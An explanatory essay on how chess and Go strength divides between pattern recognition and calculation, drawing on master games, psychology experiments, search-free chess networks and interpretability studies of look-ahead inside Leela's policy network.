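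The calculation at the end was fairly short. Karpov's last move put a knight on h5, where it attacked a bishop and a pawn. If Black exchanged queens on g6, a white pawn would recapture, vacating a square from which Karpov's second knight could attack two more pawns and the same bishop. Earlier, he had to check that his quiet moves did not let Black break out. For instance, when he pushed his pawn to f4 on move 30, Black could have captured it and opened a diagonal towards a white pawn on c3.

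For most of the game, Karpov kept chances to win on either side of the board. He also carried out smaller plans lasting several moves, such as rerouting the bishop to h5. The game record cannot show how many other lines he calculated and rejected.

Some advantages need much more exact calculation to convert. In a game between Ossip Bernstein and Jacques Mieses, annotated by Exeter Chess Club, White first stopped Black from freeing his position with a pawn advance. He then invaded on the dark squares, and his king walked from d2 to f6. On move 39 White could have taken a pawn with his rook, but a bishop check would then have won the rook. Soon afterwards the last rooks came off the board, and White let Black's bishop take two pawns while his own pawns advanced to promote. To choose that ending, he had to count how many moves each side would need to make a queen, and a miscount could have undone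 forty moves of good positional play.

The same article includes a game in which its author, a club player, reached a dominating position and lost it through three tactical blunders in four moves. It also quotes the grandmaster Reuben Fine, who wrote in 1942 that combinations with little connection to the structure of the position decided most games, even those between the greatest players. If Fine was right, positional advantages contribute less to victory than the usual explanations of master games suggest.

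Akiba Rubinstein's famous win against Rotlewi is evidence for the other side. His combination, a queen sacrifice that forced mate, worked only because his rooks already controlled open files and his bishops pointed at the white king along open diagonals. But Rubinstein still had to see the combination, and a player who missed it might have gained little from the earlier moves that made it possible.

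### Thickness and small leads in Go

Go players call stones thick when they are well connected, safe from capture and free of weaknesses. Influence is the effect of such stones on the open area around them. Even a long wall is thin if the opponent can cut it in two, because its owner will have to use a move to repair the gap when a fight begins nearby.

Thickness is harder to count than territory. A player who surrounds ten empty points can expect to score about ten, but a thick wall may yield five points or thirty, depending on later fights. Professionals judge it partly from experience with similar walls. They also calculate what would happen if the opponent tried to cut, to see whether the wall has a gap.

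The Korean professional Lee Chang-ho, who dominated international Go in the 1990s and early 2000s, became known for thick, patient play and for winning by very small margins. A small lead is enough because a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty.

A player who is 5 points ahead should therefore give up 2 of them to remove all danger rather than attack for 10 more with a one-in-five risk of losing. An engine that averages winning chances instead of centipawns makes similar choices.

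This style depends on knowing that the remaining 3-point lead is real. Lee was famous for his endgame, in which players work out how many points each remaining move is worth and what order to play them in. His opponents often found that a position they had thought close was already lost. He could decline complicated fights because he counted the simple alternatives so accurately. A calm style is therefore poor evidence that a player calculates little.

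### Asking players to think aloud

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied what chess players consider before moving by giving them unfamiliar positions and asking them to think aloud. He published the study in Dutch in 1946 and in English as *Thought and Choice in Chess* in 1965. His participants included Alekhine, Euwe and several other leading players of the time.

In the position later researchers have discussed most, five grandmasters considered an average of about 35 moves each, counting every move in every variation, and five weaker but experienced players considered about 31. The deepest variations averaged just under seven half-moves in both groups. The grandmasters still chose better moves, apparently because they concentrated on better candidates. They often returned to the same candidate several times and looked further ahead each time, which de Groot called progressive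 deepening.

This result is the main source of the claim that masters do not calculate more than other players. The groups were very small, and the weaker group was still strong by ordinary standards. People also cannot report everything they notice, least of all what they recognize immediately. In *Adaptive Expert Decision Making*, Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet (2004) used positions that required more calculation, and the stronger players searched more and deeper. Masters seem to adjust how much they calculate to the position, so the difference may not show in quiet positions.

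### Memory for positions

De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it. Masters placed nearly every piece correctly, and weaker players placed far fewer. William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test in *Perception in Chess* (1973), adding random positions as a control. They showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner each position for five seconds. When the positions came from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three placed only a few correctly.

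Chase and Simon proposed that chess masters see familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, where a beginner sees separate pieces. On this account, masters do not simply have a better memory. A castled king with its pawns and a nearby knight might form a single chunk. Simon and his colleagues estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of these patterns. If a pattern also brings to mind a typical move or plan, a master can find good candidates almost immediately.

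Later experiments supported part of this account. Gobet and Simon pooled results from many studies and found that stronger players remember even random positions slightly better, perhaps because a few familiar patterns occur by chance. But in *Recall or Evaluation of Chess Positions as Determinants of Chess Skill* (1982), Dennis Holding and Robert Reynolds showed players partly random positions that stronger players remembered no better than weaker ones. The stronger players still found better moves, so they must have been using something besides memory for familiar arrangements.

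Recognizing a familiar pattern can also keep a player from finding a better move. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Gobet gave players positions with a well-known winning combination and a shorter, less familiar one. Many found the familiar win and missed the shorter one. The players said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to squares that mattered for the solution they already had. When the experimenters removed the familiar solution, players of similar strength found the shorter one more easily.

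### Taking away time to calculate

If strong play depends mainly on recognition, masters should lose little strength when they have less time. Gobet and Simon tested this in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search in Time-Constrained Expert Problem Solving* (1996), using simultaneous games played by Garry Kasparov, then world champion. He faced about half a dozen strong opponents at a time, many of them grandmasters. If six opponents each take three minutes per move, the champion has about thirty seconds for each of his. Kasparov's results corresponded to a rating only about 100 points below his tournament rating. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition contributes much more than look-ahead to skill at this level.

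G. Daniel Lassiter objected in 2000 that 100 rating points is a substantial loss. By the Elo formula, Kasparov at full strength would score about 64 percent against himself at the strength he showed in simultaneous games. Thirty seconds is also long enough for a grandmaster to calculate several variations. The results show that Kasparov remained extremely strong with much less search than usual, but they do not show how he would have played without any.

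In *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search* (2003), Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared grandmasters' errors in slow and rapid games. A computer found more serious mistakes in the rapid games. The players presumably knew the same patterns in both, so the extra thinking time in slow games most likely let them catch errors that recognition alone had missed.

In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004), Bruce Burns studied blitz tournaments, in which each player had five minutes for the whole game, less than 5 percent of the normal time. Performance in blitz accounted for up to 81 percent of the variance in players' ordinary ratings, a correlation of 0.9. Burns also found that having less time narrowed the gaps between players, but less so among stronger ones. He took this as a sign that stronger players rely more on fast processes such as recognition.

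The correlation behind the 81 percent figure shows that good slow players tend to be good fast players, but not that recognition produces 81 percent of the quality of their moves. If three players rated 2000, 2200 and 2400 all played 300 points worse in blitz, their blitz results would predict their ordinary ratings perfectly, even though each had lost a great deal of strength. People who calculate well may also calculate quickly, so some of the skill that Burns measured in blitz could be look-ahead.

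Frenk van Harreveld, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Han van der Maas concluded instead, in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Chess Skill* (2007), that slow processes matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. They compared games at different speeds on an internet chess server and in world championship matches. In both, the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well as the time became shorter. If stronger players relied relatively more on recognition, they should have kept more of their advantage in fast games. But fast games also contain more accidental blunders, which could weaken the link between skill and results by themselves, so neither study cleanly separates recognition from search.

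In *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making* (2012), Jerad Moxley, K. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues had chess players think aloud about tactical positions. A chess program then scored the first move each player mentioned and the move the player finally chose. Stronger players had better first ideas, and further thought improved the choices of both strong and weak players on easy and hard problems. Because all the positions had a clear best move, the experiment provides less evidence about the quiet positions in which players gather small advantages.

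### Measuring how far people look ahead

Chess is so complicated that researchers cannot easily tell from a player's moves how far ahead the player looked. Bas van Opheusden, Ionatan Kuperwajs and colleagues therefore used a simpler game in *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay* (*Nature*, 2023). Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins.

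One model of human play chooses moves much as a small chess engine does. It scores positions by features such as two or three pieces in a row, explores the most promising continuations and discards moves that look poor. It also sometimes overlooks a feature, as people do. Researchers fitted the model to each person's moves and used it to estimate how deeply that person planned. They also checked the model against people's response times and eye movements.

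Better players planned further ahead, both in the laboratory and in more than ten million games from a mobile app. They also overlooked fewer features and rebuilt positions from memory more accurately, so look-ahead and recognition improved together. The planning depths depend on the model used to estimate them, and the game studied is one of immediate threats, which rewards calculation more than a slow struggle for an outpost does. Still, the study is strong evidence against the general claim that experts differ from novices only in the patterns they know.

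More recent work suggests that even grandmasters can add to those patterns quickly. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues extracted unfamiliar strategic ideas from AlphaZero and showed four grandmasters example positions with the engine's moves. All four then did better on new positions involving the same ideas. Four players are too few to establish how widely such training would work.

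Players use recognition and look-ahead together, so these experiments cannot measure what percentage each contributes. Recognition helps players choose which moves to examine and judge the positions at the end of a variation, and look-ahead lets them check whether those moves work. Grandmasters remain very strong with only seconds per move, so most of the gap between them and amateurs seems to come from recognition, which they acquire over thousands of games with clear results. Look-ahead matters most in sharp positions, when converting an advantage, and between opponents with about equally good judgement. None of the experiments removed it completely, because even in blitz a strong player can see a forced reply or two almost at once.

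## Engine games, and engines with search removed

Programmers can remove the search from an engine and measure how well it still plays, whereas researchers cannot switch off a grandmaster's ability to look ahead. The most famous examples of positional play by machines are weaker evidence about play without search, because those engines were searching at full strength.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a black stone on the fifth line, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. Players call this a shoulder hit and usually make it one line lower, because pressing down from the fifth line lets the opponent build territory along the fourth.

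Professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win, according to Hassabis (2026) in *From games to biology and beyond*. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) reported that AlphaGo was only a few points ahead when Lee resigned, but Lee said he had never felt in the lead.

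The game cannot show that AlphaGo foresaw how the stone would help, though Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, credits the program with "incredible foresight". AlphaGo chose each later move with the stone already on the board, so it could steer the fighting towards it. A well-placed stone facing the centre also has a good chance of helping somewhere over the next hundred moves.

The move does suggest that search mattered. Google estimated from its data that a human player would have chosen it with a probability of 1 in 10,000. In the version of AlphaGo that Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe, a policy network that had learned to predict human moves guides the search. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest value of

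Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the lines tried so far that begin with the move, P is the policy network's probability for the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. A move with a P of 1 in 10,000 gets almost no bonus from u, so it can become the most visited move only if the lines that begin with it keep scoring well. If the version that faced Lee worked the same way, its policy network alone would not have played move 37. The value network might have chosen the move without search, but we can't tell from the game.

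AlphaGo's evaluation measured what influence was worth in a particular position, which a general rule in favour of thick walls could not do. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* describes one game in which AlphaGo let White take three corners while its own stones built influence across the board. In another, it placed six stones along the second line, which Go players say brings only defeat. The stones gained only 4 points of territory and gave White a strong outside position, but they also kept White's groups apart. AlphaGo then slowly wore down White's influence from both sides until it had a winning lead.

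### Small leads and hopeless positions

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for any move before the end. A large win earned the same reward as a small one, so AlphaGo often gave up points it did not need.

Fan Hui, a European champion who lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in 2015, later studied the program's estimates of its winning chances. *Renewal*, his commentary on the fifth game against Lee, puts the estimate at 56 percent after move 26. At move 58, AlphaGo made an exchange that left one of its groups unable to escape capture. The estimate barely changed, although the exchange looked like a blunder. The trapped stones still limited what Black could do nearby, and a sequence that would have failed earlier now worked. By move 68, AlphaGo had gained a large profit at the bottom of the board and a strong wall, and its estimate had passed 70 percent.

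The estimate rose to 84 percent by move 90. When Lee then moved towards the centre, AlphaGo did not defend its potential territory there and soon played a solid move elsewhere. At move 144 its estimate was 92 percent, though its lead in points was small. Lee resigned at move 280.

Fan thought AlphaGo played imperfectly and might have missed a chance to decide the game around move 58. He also thought Lee gave up his best chance on move 79, when he secured a group instead of extending into the centre. Some of the advantage AlphaGo seemed to accumulate therefore came from Lee's mistake, as expected from the minimax rule.

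A program that maximizes only its chance of winning can play strangely when it is losing. In the fourth game, after Lee found a surprising move, AlphaGo began making threats that he could easily answer. Anders Kierulf, who develops the Go program SmartGo, points in *Wishful Thinking* to moves 87 and 161, which lost points or reduced AlphaGo's later opportunities. He links the bad moves to the fall in AlphaGo's winning chances. When almost every move loses against correct play, a score based only on winning barely distinguishes a sensible move from a pointless one. A human in the same position might try to stay within a few points and wait for a mistake.

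### AlphaZero's sacrifices

AlphaZero became known for giving up material for advantages that took many moves to matter. In one of the games DeepMind published from a 2017 match, Stockfish, playing Black, won a pawn on move 8. By move 45, its queen had retreated to the corner square h8, beside its king. AlphaZero then gave up a rook for a knight and placed its other rook on f6. This rook and a white pawn on h6 left the queen with no safe move. Stockfish had more material but was in effect playing without its queen, and later had to give up the queen for the rook.

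Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a longer match between AlphaZero and Stockfish in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (2018). AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. That is a score of about 57 percent, or a lead of roughly 50 Elo points. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million.

AlphaZero relied more on judgement than Stockfish did, as this thousandfold difference suggests, but it still examined about 3.6 million positions a minute. AlphaGo also searched heavily. According to Google Research's *AlphaGo*, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo. Since Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, AlphaGo could still have examined tens of thousands per second. The larger version of AlphaGo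 in Silver and colleagues' 2016 paper ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors.

These games show that engines can make good long-term investments. They cannot show whether an engine needs search to make them.

### Training a chess network to play without search

Ruoss and colleagues trained networks that predict Stockfish's scores without doing any search. They collected about 530 million different positions from 10 million Lichess games. Stockfish 16 then scored every legal move in each position, spending 50 milliseconds per move, which produced 15.3 billion scored moves. The researchers converted these scores into win percentages.

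They used these data to train transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The largest had 270 million adjustable parameters. The network took the current position and one legal move as input and learned to predict which of 128 equal intervals between 0 and 100 percent contained Stockfish's score. To choose a move, the program scores every legal move this way and plays the one with the highest average predicted score. Computer scientists call this a greedy policy because it takes the best-scoring option without examining any replies.

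The researchers also tested two other training targets with a smaller network of 9 million parameters. The table shows how these versions performed against one another, with the weakest set to 0 in each column.

| What the network predicts | How the program chooses | Relative Elo, same number of games | Relative Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's score for a legal move | Plays the move with the highest score | 492 | 252 |
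| Stockfish's score for a position | Moves to the position that is worst for the opponent | 257 | 264 |
| Stockfish's preferred move | Plays the most probable move | 0 | 0 |

One game yields about thirty times as many scored moves as positions, which explains most of the first method's lead in the third column. When trained on equal numbers of examples, both networks that learned scores were about 250 points stronger than the one that copied Stockfish's choices. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that copying works less well because the label identifies only the best move. A score also shows whether the alternatives are nearly as good or lose immediately.

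They then entered their networks in the tournament with AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0 |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6 |
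| Leela, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4 |
| Leela, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6 |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | No | 2259 | 94.5 |
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9 |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0 |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | No | 1777 | 56.1 |

Every engine that used search finished above every player that did not. The largest transformer was 412 rating points below the version of Stockfish whose scores it was trained on, so it should score between 8 and 9 points in 100 games against that version. It solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, but its expected score against AlphaZero in full games is only about 27 percent.

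The network had not memorized its answers, since only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data and almost every new game soon reaches positions that nobody has played before. Larger networks did better, as did those trained on more games. But the skill did not carry over fully to unfamiliar starting positions. On Lichess, the 9-million-parameter network had a rating of 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles each player's back row at the start.

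### What the searchless network does well and badly

Chess masters who studied the largest network's games found that it often sacrificed material for long-term gain. In one game it correctly gave up a rook for a less valuable piece. It also placed a high value on its own king's safety and would give up material and time to expose the opponent's king. An engine without explicit search at move time can therefore make the kind of long-term sacrifices AlphaZero makes, although it may still look ahead inside the network.

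Some of the network's sacrifices were unsound. In one game it gave up a knight to draw out the enemy king. Stockfish rated the sacrifice as a mistake, but the human opponent could not find the precise moves needed to gain an advantage and blundered six moves later. In another game, the network captured on b4 with a rook because it scored the resulting position as better for Black. Stockfish scored it as better for White, and the masters agreed. On the next move, the network's evaluation changed to match Stockfish's, so looking one move further ahead might have prevented the error.

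Most of the network's losses to other programs resulted from a single tactical blunder. In one game, it took a pawn on h3 with its bishop and lost a piece to a simple pawn advance. One would expect good positional judgement without calculation to fail this way, because misjudging a single forcing reply can lose the game even after forty reasonable moves.

### Why 2895 and 2299 are not comparable

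The most publicized figure was a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against human players, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. The same network was rated 2299 on Lichess when it played mainly against other programs. Its tournament rating is also 2299, but the researchers set it to that Lichess rating to fix the tournament scale, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

People and programs rarely play each other on the site, so the two groups' ratings can diverge. Each rating also rests on a modest number of games, 174 against people and 228 against programs. People often resign when they are far behind, while programs play on, so the network has to convert its advantage into a win. Programs also punish its tactical mistakes more reliably. Blitz helps the network too, because its opponents have little time to look for those mistakes.

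The 596-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much better the network plays against humans. The network's 2895 rating also doesn't place it above Leela with search, because Leela's 2858 comes from the tournament. Ruoss and colleagues sometimes used Stockfish to help the network finish games it was already winning, so even as a rating against people, 2895 doesn't reflect the network's play alone.

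### Search removed in Go

Silver and colleagues had already tried playing Go without search. They first trained a policy network to predict human moves, then had it play against earlier versions of itself and made it more likely to choose moves that led to wins. The improved network beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. With no search, it also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level that simulated 100,000 games for each move. The best earlier network without search had won 11 percent.

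However, AlphaGo played better when its search used the original network rather than the improved one, probably because human players consider a wider range of promising moves, while the improved network concentrated on a single move. Training a network to play well alone is a slightly different task from training it to guide a search.

The largest published gap between play with and without search comes from AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated its neural network at 3055 without search and the full system at 5185. The version of AlphaGo that used a large search to beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 was rated 3144. By these ratings, the network alone should score about 37 percent against that version.

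If the Elo formula held across a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win about five games in a million against its own full system. Search added far more to the Go system than to the chess engines in the tournament. But the full Go system had five seconds per move on specialized hardware, so the difference may come from the amount of search as well as from the game.

### Newer chess networks

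Better network designs have since made searchless chess somewhat stronger. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) built a transformer for Leela that represents relations between squares in a way suited to chess, where the squares most relevant to each other are often far apart. For example, a bishop in one corner can attack the opposite corner.

Monroe and Chalmers's largest model, with about 240 million parameters, played 1,000 games against the 270-million-parameter transformer from Ruoss and colleagues. With the older network's rating fixed at 2299, the new model was rated 2347 when it played its policy's first choice and 2385 when it scored the position after every legal move. The 86-point lead in the second case gives an expected score of about 62 percent. The policy version also needed about a thirtieth of the computation. Monroe and Chalmers list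 lower ratings for AlphaZero's networks than Ruoss and colleagues do, so their results cannot be combined directly into one ranking.

One of their examples shows the network evaluating a positional advantage directly. In a game between Leela and Stockfish, Black could trap a white rook on b3 by advancing a pawn to b4. The new model gave this move a probability of 37 percent, more than any other, and estimated Black's chances at 40 percent for a win and 54 percent for a draw. The researchers then removed White's pawn from b2, so that the rook could escape. This improved Black's material balance by a pawn, but the model's estimate of Black's winning chances fell to 17 percent and the probability of the pawn move fell to less than 5 percent. The model had evidently learned that trapping the rook was worth more than an extra pawn.

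Leela, playing with search and an earlier network, won that game. Stockfish had examined hundreds of millions of positions, but its evaluation did not show that it had the worse position until several moves later.

### Amortised planning

Ruoss and colleagues call their method amortised planning because the computation Stockfish does to score the training moves is spread over the many moves the network later chooses. Scoring all those training moves one after another would have taken Stockfish 8,864 days, or about 24 years. The trained network chooses a move in 57 milliseconds on average, compared with about 1.5 seconds for the version of Stockfish that produced the scores.

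The planning therefore happens during training. When Stockfish gives an outpost a high score, it has already examined some possible continuations. The network learns to predict the result of that search from the position alone. It can then evaluate positions that Stockfish never scored, but the quality of the original search limits what it can learn. Ruoss and colleagues note that a network trained this way is unlikely to become much stronger than the engine that produced its training data.

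Self-play engines do something similar without an outside teacher. Monroe and Chalmers's training games came from an earlier Leela network that searched 600 positions per move. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move in self-play, and its network learned to predict the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. Better predictions then made the next search stronger. A network trained this way keeps much of what the search found, even when it later plays without search.

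AlphaGo's improved policy network is a partial exception. During self-play, it chose moves without search and learned only from whether it won. Trial and error can therefore build some of the same judgement. But the network had started by imitating human moves in 30 million positions, and human players calculate before they move. Its results also fell far short of the full system's.

### Failing to finish a won game

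The largest transformer could reach an overwhelming advantage and then fail to win. Ruoss and colleagues call this "indecisiveness in the face of overwhelming victory", and it results from how they scored positions.

Each of the network's 128 intervals covers about 0.78 percentage points, so the top one begins at 127/128, or 99.22 percent. By the Lichess formula, this corresponds to

centipawns = ln(127) / 0.00368208 ≈ 1,316

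An advantage of about thirteen pawns therefore gets the same label as an advantage of thirty or a forced mate of any length. These labels don't train the network to recognize which of these positions is closest to the end of the game.

In one game against a human with a blitz rating of 2145, the smallest transformer could have forced mate in three moves by putting a knight on h6. It put the knight on d6 instead, which forced mate in five. The delay would have been harmless if the transformer had then followed the five-move route, but it had no memory of its previous choice and could have started a different route on every turn.

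Each extra move also adds another chance of a mistake. If the program had a 0.5 percent chance per move of throwing away the win, fifty unnecessary moves would raise the total risk to about 22 percent. The real program sometimes drew such games and occasionally lost them.

Draws by repetition were a further problem. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, but the network saw only the current board, so it could not tell whether a position had occurred before. The researchers added a check that lowered a move's score to 50 percent if it would cause a third repetition. This helped when the draw was one move away, but the program still could not plan ahead to avoid being forced into one. The network received the count for the fifty-move rule, but a winning position usually keeps its 100 percent label until that count is close to the limit.

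To help the network finish games, the researchers checked whether its five highest-scoring moves were all above 99 percent. If Stockfish also scored all five above 99 percent, the program played the one Stockfish ranked first. This restored search for the part of the game in which the network's scores were no longer informative.

Using more intervals would barely help. Doubling their number to 256 would raise the start of the top interval only to about 1,500 centipawns, and all forced mates would still have the same value. Accurate scores that included the distance to mate would solve the problem, even for a program that cannot remember its earlier moves.

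The failure is therefore more specific than a general inability to win without a plan. Full engines also choose afresh on every turn, and they usually finish won games because their search finds a shorter route to mate. Choosing afresh becomes a problem when moves that make progress score no better than moves that delay. AlphaGo made its pointless threats in the fourth game against Lee at the opposite end of the scale, when nearly every move had a low chance of winning.

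### Conversion by engines with search

Engines that search still differ in how well they convert an advantage into a win. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) starts many games from openings that favour one side. The two engines play each opening twice, with colours reversed, so each tries both to win from the better position and to defend the worse one.

In the final of the nineteenth season, in 2020, Stockfish beat Leela by 18 wins to 9, with 73 draws. The score was level after 51 games. *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal* attributes Stockfish's later lead to less balanced openings, from which Leela converted superior positions less often than Stockfish did. In several of the worst openings, both engines won with the favoured side, so the gap came mainly from openings where the advantage was harder to convert.

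Games 47 and 48 began from the same opening, which gave Black's bishop on b7 little to do. As White, Leela had a strong knight against a weak bishop, and it also had an isolated pawn to attack. It soon traded the knight for the bishop to win the pawn, but Stockfish found enough activity to draw. With colours reversed, Leela chose a passive position and waited, and Stockfish eventually won.

Game 60 lasted 164 moves. Stockfish had more space but no clear way to break through, and its score stayed near +1.14 for a long time. On move 143 it offered a pawn. Leela captured it with a rook that had been guarding the back rank, and seven moves later Stockfish sacrificed its queen. Leela's scattered pieces could not stop a white pawn from promoting. Stockfish had kept a safe advantage for more than a hundred moves, but it needed precise calculation to win.

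The match cannot completely separate skill at converting advantages from skill at defending, because each engine had to convert against the other's defence. In game 83, Stockfish accepted an inferior ending and held it for 161 moves. In the return game, Leela kept the queens on the board, looked for counterplay and lost quickly. Part of Stockfish's better conversion rate may therefore reflect Leela's weaker defence.

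## What happens inside a network that plays without search

A network that builds no search tree may still work out future moves inside its layers. Nobody programs it to do this, but training reinforces whatever calculations produce good moves, and looking ahead is one way to find them. The network could instead learn a large collection of rules about the present position. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, illustrate such a rule with the fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. A network could learn from the arrangement of the pieces alone that forks are usually good, without representing the capture that follows.

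Researchers trying to tell the two apart have mostly studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero with the search switched off. Jenner and colleagues used a version that is a transformer with 109 million parameters and 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates these lists. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information from one square's list to another's. At the end, the network scores each possible move using the lists for the piece's starting and destination squares.

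### How researchers look inside

Activation patching tests whether a group of numbers inside the network affects its choice of move. Researchers run the network on a chess position and on a copy altered, perhaps by removing one pawn, so that the original's best move no longer works. They then rerun the original position, but replace the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the network now rates that move much lower, its choice depended on those numbers.

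Ablation deletes part of the network's computation instead of replacing it. Researchers might zero out the connection that one attention head uses to pass information between two squares, then measure how much the network's output changes.

To probe a network, researchers train a small separate model to predict something, such as a future move, from the numbers the network computes internally. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The probe might also have learned to compute the answer itself, so researchers train another probe on a copy of the network with random parameters and compare the results.

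### Future moves in Leela's network

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook move before it chooses the knight move. The researchers guessed that it would store the rook move in the list for h4.

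The patching results fit that guess. In the middle layers, the landing square of the player's second move had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first. Replacing that square's numbers in layer 10 reduced the odds of the correct move, on average, by enough to lower a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. Among squares with no obvious role in the solution, patching the most influential one in each puzzle would, on average, have lowered it only to about 37 percent.

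One attention head in layer 12 often passed information from the landing square of the second move to that of the first, where it could affect the immediate choice. This connection is one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero reduced the odds of the correct move by at least as much as a drop in probability from 50 to 18 percent. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together had much less effect.

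Other heads follow the way one type of piece moves. Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the second move is a rook move, the rook heads could help the network represent what the rook would attack from its new square. In puzzles with longer solutions, they blocked the matching heads from passing on information from that square. In 60 percent of these puzzles, the odds of the correct first move fell at least as much as in the strongest cases above.

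A probe given the landing square of the first move predicted the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe was 15 percent accurate on a network with random parameters.

The probe shows that the network contains information about the second move, and the interventions show that the network uses it. In these positions, Leela's network therefore uses look-ahead even when it plays without search. The evidence is strongest for sacrifices. In 83 percent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece there. All the effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, where the special connection in layer 12 mattered less than the rest of that head.

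### How far ahead, and along how many lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles and reported that the network processes information up to seven half-moves ahead, which reaches the player's own fourth move. Disrupting the landing square of the player's third move affected the choice of the first in most types of puzzle. The evidence for the fourth move is much weaker, since a probe predicted it with low accuracy, though still better than on a random network.

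The results also depended heavily on the type of puzzle. Effects were strong when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved somewhere else, but weak when the player recaptured on the square where the opponent had just landed. The head in layer 12 mattered most in puzzles that ended in checkmate, and a different head in the same layer was more active in the others.

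Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which the network gave roughly equal probabilities to two good first moves. Disrupting the follow-up move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. This suggests that the network can evaluate the consequences of two moves at once before choosing one. The version in these experiments receives only the current position, so it cannot carry a decision over from one turn to the next.

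Cruz acknowledges that these methods cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network may have learned a sacrifice and its follow-up as a single pattern, much as a master may recall the typical continuation from a familiar position. Even then, information about a future move would be affecting the present choice, which is enough to count as look-ahead.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a newer Leela network in ordinary positions. They approximated its layers with a large set of simpler features, many of which respond to something a chess player would recognize, such as the squares a bishop can reach. For each candidate move, they then identified the 100 features that most influenced its probability.

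In random positions from real games, the sets of features for the network's top two moves overlapped by 7 percent on average, or about 13 features. The overlap was below 2 percent when the network rated one move much higher than the other, and about 14 percent when both moves were by the same piece. The network therefore seems to evaluate different moves largely in parallel. This is not evidence that it looks ahead in those positions, because a network that evaluated every move by fixed rules would probably also use different features for a knight move and a rook move.

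### Correct solutions that the network discards

Leela's network sometimes finds a winning move in its inner layers and then chooses another, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025). The paper uses a version of the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. In a tournament between networks shortened this way, those that stopped after layers 5 and 10 were rated 993 and 1082. The one that stopped after layer 13 was rated 1670, and the full network, with one more layer, was rated 2268.

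The later layers clearly improve the network's play overall, but they also remove some correct answers. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if an intermediate layer solves it and the full network does not. Using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. In every forgotten puzzle they kept, the full network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 percent once the correct earlier moves had been played.

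About 87 percent of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and 77 percent began with a check. The network replaced the solution with a quiet move in 68.3 percent of cases. Almost half of the puzzles ended in checkmate, often in two moves.

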